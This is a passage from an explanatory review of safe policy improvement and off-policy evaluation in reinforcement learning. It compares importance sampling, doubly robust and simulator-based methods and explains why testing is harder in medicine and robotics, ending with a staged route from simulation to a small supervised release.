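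Exact bounds can also be too cautious to be useful. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, an adapted version of HCPI with an exact bound found no improvements, although at least half of the candidates were better than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues found that HCPI worked best at a nominal confidence of 10%, which reflects the same excessive caution.

### Adding a model

Another way to evaluate a new policy is to estimate a model of the environment from the records and simulate the policy in it. This avoids the huge weights, so the estimates vary much less from one dataset to the next. But if the model is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too, and more data will not necessarily correct it. Jiang and Li warn that the size of this error is hard to determine from the data.

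Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance sampling. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. For a single decision, the estimate from one record is

V + w·(r − R),

where V is the reward the model predicts under the new policy, w is the weight, r is the reward that the record shows and R is the reward the model predicted for the recorded action.

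For example, suppose a patient's condition scores 70 after treatment, the weight is 2.4, and the model predicted 66 for this treatment and 64 for the new policy overall. Ordinary importance sampling counts this patient as 2.4 × 70 = 168. The doubly robust estimate is 64 + 2.4 × (70 − 66) = 73.6. When the weights are correct and the model comes from separate data, the corrections offset the model's errors on average, so the estimate is unbiased.

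For longer episodes, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step. On Mountain Car, their doubly robust method was more accurate than both ordinary and weighted importance sampling in all four comparisons. In a sailing problem, weighted importance sampling was equally good in two of four comparisons. The doubly robust method removes the variation due to which actions the baseline happened to take, but not the variation due to how patients respond. With a perfect model, its variance in the history-based setting equals the lower limit they proved, which can grow exponentially.

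Hanna and colleagues used the bootstrap to turn both kinds of estimate into lower bounds. They ran a million simulated trials of each policy to find its true performance, then computed the bounds for each of 400 independent datasets in the Mountain Car task and 100 in CliffWorld. Both methods produced tight bounds with less data than importance sampling alone, and their error rates were about 5% or less except on the smallest datasets. But with only 100 datasets, an observed error rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

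The CliffWorld experiment also included a model of the wrong form. With this model, the purely model-based bound settled at a value that was too low, and more data did not correct it. The error was harmless because it only made the policy look worse than it was, but an equally wrong model could have made the policy look better and the bound unsafe. Hanna and colleagues derived a limit on the model's error, but it was too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

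They recommend exact bounds with importance sampling when safety must be strict and there is enough data, and the doubly robust version when the model's quality is unknown. They recommend a purely model-based bound if the new policy always chooses the same action in a given state, or if nobody knows the baseline's probabilities.

### Finding small improvements in one decision

Three recent methods avoid the horizon problem by addressing problems where each person receives one decision, such as whether to send them a text message. But improvements in these problems are small compared with the variation between people, so a safe method may return the baseline nearly every time. All three methods therefore try to detect real improvements more often at the same error level.

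CSPI-MT, the method of Cho and colleagues, applies to policies with a cutoff, such as "treat everyone over 50". Like HCPI, it uses 20% of the data to choose a policy and 80% to test it, but it directly tests the difference between the new policy and the baseline. Only people whom the two policies would treat differently affect this comparison. If the baseline treats everyone over 60 and the new policy treats everyone over 50, both treat a 70-year-old, so that person's outcome adds no noise. The method also uses doubly robust estimates to reduce the remaining variation.

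CSPI-MT's other improvement is to test several cutoffs at once, because a single choice made from 20% of the data is often unlucky. Testing five unrelated policies with an overall error rate of 5% would require each estimated gain to be 2.32 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.645 for a single policy. But similar cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so their errors are correlated and the required number is between 1.645 and 2.32. CSPI-MT finds it by simulating 10,000 sets of correlated errors. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds others with larger estimated gains, as long as all of them are expected to pass together.

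Cho and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each error level. At the 5% level, CSPI-MT and a simpler version that tests one cutoff both found improvements more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test in two artificial problems. They did so about 50% more often on data from a French experiment with 33,797 unemployed people. In that case, the policy used age to decide who should receive publicly rather than privately run job counselling, and the outcome was whether people found work within six months. The results from the artificial problems may overstate the gains, because CSPI-MT's regression model had the correct form. Cho and colleagues also report that the error rate stayed at the chosen level in a problem where no cutoff was better than the baseline.

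*SNPL* is about a company that wants to improve one outcome without harming others. In its main example, the company wants to use text messages to keep more users active without raising the cost of the messages by more than 50%. It has 2,949 candidate policies to choose from. The company could choose a policy using part of the data and test it on the rest, but this leaves less data for each step. It could instead test every policy on all the data, but correcting for thousands of tests makes each one very strict.

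SNPL uses the whole dataset for both steps and limits the resulting bias with a technique from data privacy. It adds random noise while selecting a shortlist of at most ten policies, so that changing any one record would hardly affect which policies make the list. This prevents the selection from adapting much to the quirks of individual records. The method then tests the shortlist on the same data at a slightly stricter error level. It returns the passing policy with the best estimated main outcome, or the baseline if none pass.

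With the paper's settings, the correction reduces the permitted error from 10% to about 8.1%. If this is divided equally among ten policies and two conditions, each estimate must be on the right side of its limit by about 2.65 standard errors. For all 2,949 policies, the figure would be 4.14, which would take about 2.4 times as much data. SNPL's test is a little stricter than the one used when the data is split in half, so its advantage over splitting probably comes from choosing with all the data and having ten chances to pass instead of one.

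*Policy Learning with Abstention* lets a policy leave some decisions to a default, which can be the baseline. The method first identifies the policies that could plausibly be the best, given the data. The new policy follows them where they agree and uses the default where they disagree. This can make improvements easier to detect. Suppose a treatment helps half of all people by six percentage points and does nothing for the others. Treating everyone and treating only the half it helps both raise the average by three points, but in the second case only half the people add noise to the comparison, so detecting the same gain takes half as much data. In the paper's experiments, the error rate stayed within the promised 5%.

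### Resampling a real experiment

To count a method's errors, a researcher needs to know which policies are worse than the baseline, and real data never show this directly. As a substitute, the researcher can treat the participants in a large randomised experiment as the whole population and estimate how well each policy performs on them. The researcher then draws a small random sample of these participants to imitate a new, smaller experiment, runs the method on the sample and checks the result against the estimates. This process is repeated with hundreds of samples.

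The text-message data in *SNPL* come from an experiment with about 1.2 million observations, in which each person had an equal chance of either treatment. The researchers used most of the data to construct the candidate policies, which left about 13,000 records for the test. For each sample size, they drew 300 samples with replacement from these records, and they used estimates in place of the true effects.

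SNPL found acceptable policies up to 300% more often than the other methods and achieved up to 150% larger gains. It never returned a policy that was estimated to break one of the conditions, so its estimated error rate was zero. This rate counts only the simulations in which a method returned something other than the baseline, so a method that usually keeps the baseline but does harm when it changes the policy would have a high error rate. The rate can therefore be based on far fewer than 300 simulations. If a method changed the policy in only 59, for example, its true error rate could be as high as 5% even if none of those changes broke a condition.

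The values treated as the truth are estimates from the full dataset, so they are uncertain too. Even with all 13,000 records, the estimates for some policies were only 0.008 standard errors from a limit, which gives almost no indication of whether those policies really meet the condition. Resampling also can't reveal problems that affect the whole experiment, such as participants who differ from the company's future users. The French employment data have the same limitations, because the truth is again estimated from the full dataset.

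### Why medicine is harder

The main criticism of off-policy evaluation in medicine is that it often rests on very few patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, each with 20 treatment decisions, and evaluates a policy that always chooses the doctors' most common treatment. If the doctors choose that treatment 80% of the time, only about 23 patients received it at every step, and all the others have a weight of zero. With 23 patients and a recovery rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 16 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is far too wide to detect an improvement of two points. This policy is close to normal practice, and one that differed more might not match any patients in the records.

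The hospital also has to estimate the probabilities in the weights, because doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each treatment. Small errors in these estimates multiply with each decision. If the true probability is 50% and the estimate is 45%, each decision makes the weight 11% too large, and after 20 decisions it is more than eight times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels errors that are the same for every patient, but not errors that differ between patients. Hanna and colleagues therefore note that a model-based estimate may be the only option when the doctors' policy is unknown. Neither approach corrects for the missing severity information in the earlier example, where a drug appeared to do harm because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients.

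One partial solution is to change fewer decisions. If the new policy follows the doctors' own mix of treatments at 18 of the 20 steps, the ratios at those steps are 1 and don't affect the weight. If, at the other two steps, it always chooses a treatment that doctors use half the time, about 500 of the 2,000 patients match. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* applies a related idea to hypotension, changing treatment only where the records contain enough similar decisions. Changing fewer decisions makes the evaluation much more reliable, but the policy can improve only those few decisions.

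Staying close to normal practice at every step also helps. In the earlier table, a policy that chooses its preferred treatment 60% of the time instead of 50% needs only 2.2 records to match one live trial over 20 steps, so records from 2,000 patients would be as informative as about 900 live trials. However, a smaller change is likely to bring a smaller improvement, and detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many patients.

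Researchers disagree more about using a model to fill the gaps. A model can combine information from patients whose treatment only partly matched the new policy, and it may be the only way to get any estimate. But where the records contain no similar patients, the result depends on the model's assumptions. Jiang and Li argue for making as few assumptions as possible when evaluating a policy, even if training it required strong ones, because each assumption makes the estimate less credible. Hanna and colleagues' Mountain Car model handled gaps cautiously by assuming that an untried action leaves the car where it is. In medicine, the cautious assumption is less obvious, because a patient who receives no effective treatment may get worse.

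A defender of HCPI could also say that having few matching records makes the method cautious, not dangerous. With an exact bound and correct weights, a candidate policy that matches only 23 patients will almost certainly fail the test, and the hospital will keep its present policy. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to studies that report only an estimate, or an approximate bound from a handful of patients, and present it as evidence that a policy would save lives. The effective sample size helps readers recognise such cases. If a hospital's 2,000 records have an effective sample size of 23, it still needs either a different candidate policy or a live trial.

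## What can simulators show before deployment?

A simulator can show that a method is unsafe and measure how often it fails in simulation. That failure rate applies to a real ward only as far as the simulator resembles the ward, and someone has to check how close the resemblance is.

Researchers use simulators because they can run the full test with a fresh dataset for every run, measure a policy's performance easily or even calculate it exactly, and try a bad policy without harming anyone. What a result implies about a real system depends mainly on whether researchers invented the simulator's probabilities, derived them from physics or estimated them from records.

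### Small problems with exact answers

Wet Chicken is an invented problem about a boat on a river that ends in a waterfall. The river is a 5 × 5 grid with 25 states, one for each cell. The reward at each step is the boat's distance from the start, between 0 and 4. Rewards are therefore highest near the waterfall, but a boat that goes over the edge returns to the start. The boater can drift, paddle back at half or full power, or move to either side.

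In the middle cell, the stream carries the boat 1.2 cells towards the waterfall, and turbulence shifts it by up to 2.3 cells either way. Paddling back at full power moves the boat back two cells, and half power moves it back one. Neither choice can send the boat over the edge in one step, and half power leaves it almost a cell closer to the waterfall on average. Whether half power is the better choice depends on the risks in later steps, which an SPI method has to work out from records. Scholl compares offline learning to watching an experienced boater from the bank and then taking to the river with a new strategy, without trying anything out first.

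Scholl and colleagues used a baseline that heads for the middle cell and, once there, paddles back at full power. In 10% of steps, it instead picks one of the five actions at random. They designed it from the general layout of the river without using the optimal policy, unlike the baseline in the random environments described earlier, which was a degraded version of the optimal policy.

Solving 25 linear equations gives a policy's exact performance, which is 29.8 for the baseline, 20.7 for random paddling and 43.1 for the best policy. Dividing by 20 gives average distances from the start of about 1.5, 1.0 and 2.2 cells.

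*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022) first reported a comparison of nine methods, each run 10,000 times. Some methods, such as SPIBB, restrict the new policy. Others, such as RaMDP, lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. DUIPI does this by estimating how uncertain each action's value is and subtracting a multiple of it.

RaMDP had the best mean performance in Wet Chicken, but the restricting methods did better in the worst 1% of runs. The heuristic Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was the safest. Ordinary batch learning did so badly in its worst runs that its curve lies outside the plot.

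The methods' ranking changed with the environment. On large datasets from the random environments, DUIPI had the best worst-case results, but it did poorly in Wet Chicken, apparently because it estimated the uncertainty badly there. The best settings also changed. Scholl and colleagues searched for each method's best setting in each environment and found a penalty of 0.05 for RaMDP in the random environments. Laroche and colleagues had settled on 0.003 in their grid, although returns lie between 0 and 1 in both. A hospital can't repeat such a search on its patients, so it can't count on the failure rate that a well-tuned method had in simulation.

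As in the grid, SPIBB's guarantee at its tuned threshold, here 7 samples, doesn't rule out any possible performance. Scholl and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with settings chosen to give meaningful guarantees for returns between 0 and 80. They left out SPIBB because guaranteeing a loss of at most 8 would take about 2 million samples of every state-action pair. (The paper prints 1.83 million, which matches an error probability of 0.95 instead of the stated 0.05.) The baseline now acted randomly in 20% of steps, and its performance was 29.5.

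| Recorded steps | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, worst 1% of runs | Guaranteed | DUIPI, worst 1% of runs | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

(These figures for Adv-Soft-SPIBB use an error bound that takes the variance of the returns into account. With the simpler bound, it reached only 32.1 after a million steps.)

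Adv-Soft-SPIBB's guarantee of 21.5 is hardly better than the 20.7 of random paddling. The settings allowed a policy to fall below its guaranteed value in 1% of runs, but none did in 10,000 runs, so the true rate is probably below 0.03%. This suggests that the guarantees are too cautious. DUIPI's guarantee is much tighter but only approximate, because the method ignores correlations between errors and assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Its bound still held, which researchers could check only because they knew each policy's true performance.

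Researchers still test methods on small synthetic problems. Galesloot and colleagues included Wet Chicken in their 2026 experiments, and others have used Resource Gathering, a 376-state problem in which an agent collects valuables on a map and may be attacked on the way home. If a method often fails on such problems, there is little reason to trust it on a larger system. A low failure rate shows that the idea and the code work under similar conditions, but it is almost no evidence of how the method would perform in a particular hospital, because the probabilities in these problems were not derived from one.

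### Physics simulators

A physics simulator computes what happens next using equations for processes such as motion, contact between objects or the body's response to insulin. The helicopter and diabetes experiments described earlier used such simulators. A low failure rate in such a simulator shows that a method can handle continuous measurements and long sequences of decisions. How far this result applies to the real system depends on how accurate the equations and their constants are. Badithela and colleagues list friction, contact, lighting and surface textures among the things that robot simulators get wrong.

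Testing a policy in the simulator that trained it hides such errors. If simulated cups never slip, a policy that grips loosely will pass every simulated test but drop real cups. Yang and colleagues warn that policies overfit to a simulator's quirks in this way, so their benchmark, RoboLab, tests only policies that learned from recordings of real robots. Five such policies completed between 3.4% and 28% of its household tasks.

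Yang and colleagues report that these results correlate with those of real-world benchmarks. This supports using RoboLab to rank policies, but it does not show that the success rates are accurate. If a simulator overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would be perfect, yet a policy that fails 25% of the time would seem to fail only 5%.

The SPI criterion compares two policies, so a simulator error that affects both equally cancels out. An error in how the simulator models slipping cups would not cancel out if the baseline grips firmly and the new policy grips loosely. An SPI method is supposed to change the baseline's behaviour, so the two policies will often depend on different parts of the simulator.

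### Simulators fitted to the same records

Nobody has equations for how a patient will respond to every treatment. A hospital could instead estimate a simulator from its records, but using it to test a policy learned from the same records would be circular. Where the data are sparse, chance errors affect the policy and the simulator in the same way.

In an invented example, a standard treatment cures 70% of patients, and the hospital has used it often enough to estimate that rate accurately. A rare treatment cures 50%, but only three patients in the records received it. A simple method recommends whichever treatment has the higher recorded cure rate, so it switches to the rare one only if all three patients were cured. This happens in one dataset out of eight, and the method then returns a policy with a cure rate 20 percentage points below the baseline.

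The hospital now fits a simulator to its records and tests the method in it. In each run, the simulator generates a new dataset, again with three patients on the rare treatment, and the method makes its choice. The simulator's cure rates serve as the truth.

| Cures among the three patients | Share of datasets | Policy the hospital receives | Failure rate measured in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
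| 3 | 12.5% | 20 points worse | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | Same as the baseline | 30% |
| 1 | 37.5% | Same as the baseline | 4% |
| 0 | 12.5% | Same as the baseline | 0% |

In the top row, the simulated cure rate of the rare treatment is 100%. Every simulated dataset shows this rate, so the method always chooses the rare treatment, which is the correct choice in the simulator. Even a million runs would therefore find no failures in the one case where the hospital has received a harmful policy.

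With two cures, the simulated cure rate is 67%. All three simulated patients are then cured 30% of the time, and when this happens the method wrongly chooses the slightly worse treatment. The measured failure rate averaged over all possible datasets is 12.5%, which happens to be correct. But the hospital has only this one dataset, on which the test gives a false alarm about a harmless policy.

Fitting the simulator to separate data would help. If another hospital had also given the rare treatment to three patients, a simulator fitted to its records would, seven times out of eight, show the treatment to be worse than the standard one. Separate data doesn't help with treatments that neither hospital has tried, or when both sets of records omit the same information.

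A simulator has to assume what an action does if the records contain no example of it. DUIPI does the same when it estimates transition probabilities, and Scholl and colleagues found that it sometimes chose actions that did not appear in the data. They called this "highly dangerous" and added a rule that avoids such actions where possible, which greatly improved DUIPI's performance. They could see the problem because the probabilities in their benchmarks did not come from the data. Those actions could have looked safe in a simulator that used DUIPI's own assumptions.

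Learned world models, neural networks that predict what a robot's camera would see after each action, often as video, raise the same concern on a larger scale. Badithela and colleagues note that a text or image prompt is enough to set up a new scene, which is much quicker than building one in a physics simulator. But world models can hallucinate, and they still have trouble with real-world dynamics. If a world model and a policy are trained on the same recordings, they also have the same gaps in their training data.

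### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses a small number of real trials to measure a simulator's error and correct for it. The experimenter draws a set of test conditions at random, such as objects for a robot to pick up, and builds a simulated copy of each one. The policy then attempts all of them in simulation and a randomly chosen few in reality. Every attempt receives a score between 0 and 1. The estimate of the policy's real performance is

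(average of all simulated scores) + (average of real score − simulated score in the paired trials).

This works much like the doubly robust estimate described earlier. In one experiment, a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate was tested with other objects. It scored 0.246 on 60 real objects and 0.188 on their simulated copies, so the simulated score was 0.058 too low. Adding this difference to the average of 0.175 over all 760 simulated objects gives an estimated real-world score of 0.233.

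To get a confidence interval, SureSim tests each possible value of the true average by betting against it, as N-SCORE does with its null hypothesis. The interval consists of the values that the bets have not ruled out. It is valid for any number of trials, even if the simulator is badly wrong. This guarantee requires scores with known limits, test conditions drawn independently from the range of interest, and a random choice of which conditions to test in reality.

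The experiments met the requirement about test conditions only approximately. The real objects came from a collection of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a library of 3D models. In a test of π0, a general-purpose robot policy, the simulated scores averaged 0.820 for copies of the real objects and 0.772 for the library objects. The formula treats this gap as due to chance, so its estimate is 0.778, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the library objects are instead harder to handle, the estimate is too low for the objects that the robot will meet.

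The saving in real trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results.

| Policy and test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated score | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

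When simulations are plentiful, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which is the average of the differences between real and simulated scores. For the tomato policy, these differences have about half the variance of the real scores, so SureSim could ideally save about half the real trials. It saved less because an interval that is valid for any sample size has to be wider. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulations, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. (Each object counts as one trial here, but the robot attempted it from five positions, so the experiment took 300 real attempts.)

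An interval of that width extends eight points either side of its centre. Reducing this to two points would take roughly 16 times as many real trials, so although SureSim reduces the number of real trials needed, small losses remain hard to detect.

With three starting positions, π0 had an average real score of 0.983, and the simulator could not predict the few trials that went wrong, so subtracting the simulated scores added noise. The intervals remained valid, but no version of SureSim did better than the real trials alone, however many simulations it used. This is discouraging for safety testing, because a policy that is nearly ready for release should rarely fail, and a simulator then has to predict rare failures to help.

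Badithela and colleagues improved the correlation without extra real trials by using the same random seed in reality and simulation, and by averaging each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. They also tested SureSim with a second simulator in place of the real world. The two simulators differed in their lighting, and their scores had a correlation of 0.97, far higher than in any comparison with a real robot. Using one simulator to represent reality can therefore make the problem look much easier than it is.

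A hospital could use this approach only after it had begun treating patients under the new policy, because the correction needs real outcomes. Until then, it would have to rely on tests that don't put the policy in control.

### From simulation to a small release

It makes sense to run the tests in order of risk, so that a policy which fails early never reaches a patient.

| Step | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
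|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problems | Mistakes in the method or its code | Anything specific to the real system |
| Simulator of the real system | Policies that fail even under simplified conditions | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Recorded data | Policies that do clearly worse in well-recorded situations | Harm where records are few or incomplete |
| Shadow operation | Missing inputs, impossible doses, unfamiliar patients | Effects of treatments that the doctors did not give |
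| Small supervised release | Frequent serious harm | Rare harm and small average losses |

In shadow operation, the new policy receives live data and makes recommendations, but the doctors do not act on them. This reveals practical faults that may not show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour after the decision. If the policy makes 3,000 independent recommendations and none is outside the permitted dose range, the rate of such errors is probably below 0.1%. The hospital can also use the new records from shadow operation for an off-policy estimate that is independent of the training data.

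A test in which the policy only advises doctors can't show what its treatments would have done to patients. When the policy and the doctors disagree, the patient receives the doctors' treatment, and what happens next results from that choice. After a few such disagreements, the policy is advising on a patient in a condition that its own decisions might never have produced.

In a supervised release, the policy controls treatment for a few patients while doctors watch and can overrule it, and the hospital can then expand the release in stages. If none of the patients in a stage has a severe complication, the zero-failure rule rules out only complication rates above roughly 10% for a first stage of 30 patients, and rates above roughly 1% for a stage of 300. Detecting small losses in average performance still takes thousands of patients.

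If doctors overrule the policy's worst recommendations, the hospital is testing the policy and the doctors together, so letting the policy act alone afterwards would mean deploying something the hospital hasn't tested.

Passing several steps is less reassuring when they all depend on the same records. In the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to severe cases, a simulator fitted to the records and an off-policy estimate would both wrongly predict that stopping the drug helps patients. Outcomes during shadow operation would not reveal the error either, because the doctors would keep prescribing the drug.

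The disagreements could reveal it, because the policy would advise against the drug for every patient who received it, and nine out of ten of those patients would be severe cases. A doctor who reviewed these cases might notice the pattern within a few dozen patients. A live trial would need about 1,600 patients under each policy to detect the actual fall in recovery from 55% to 50%.
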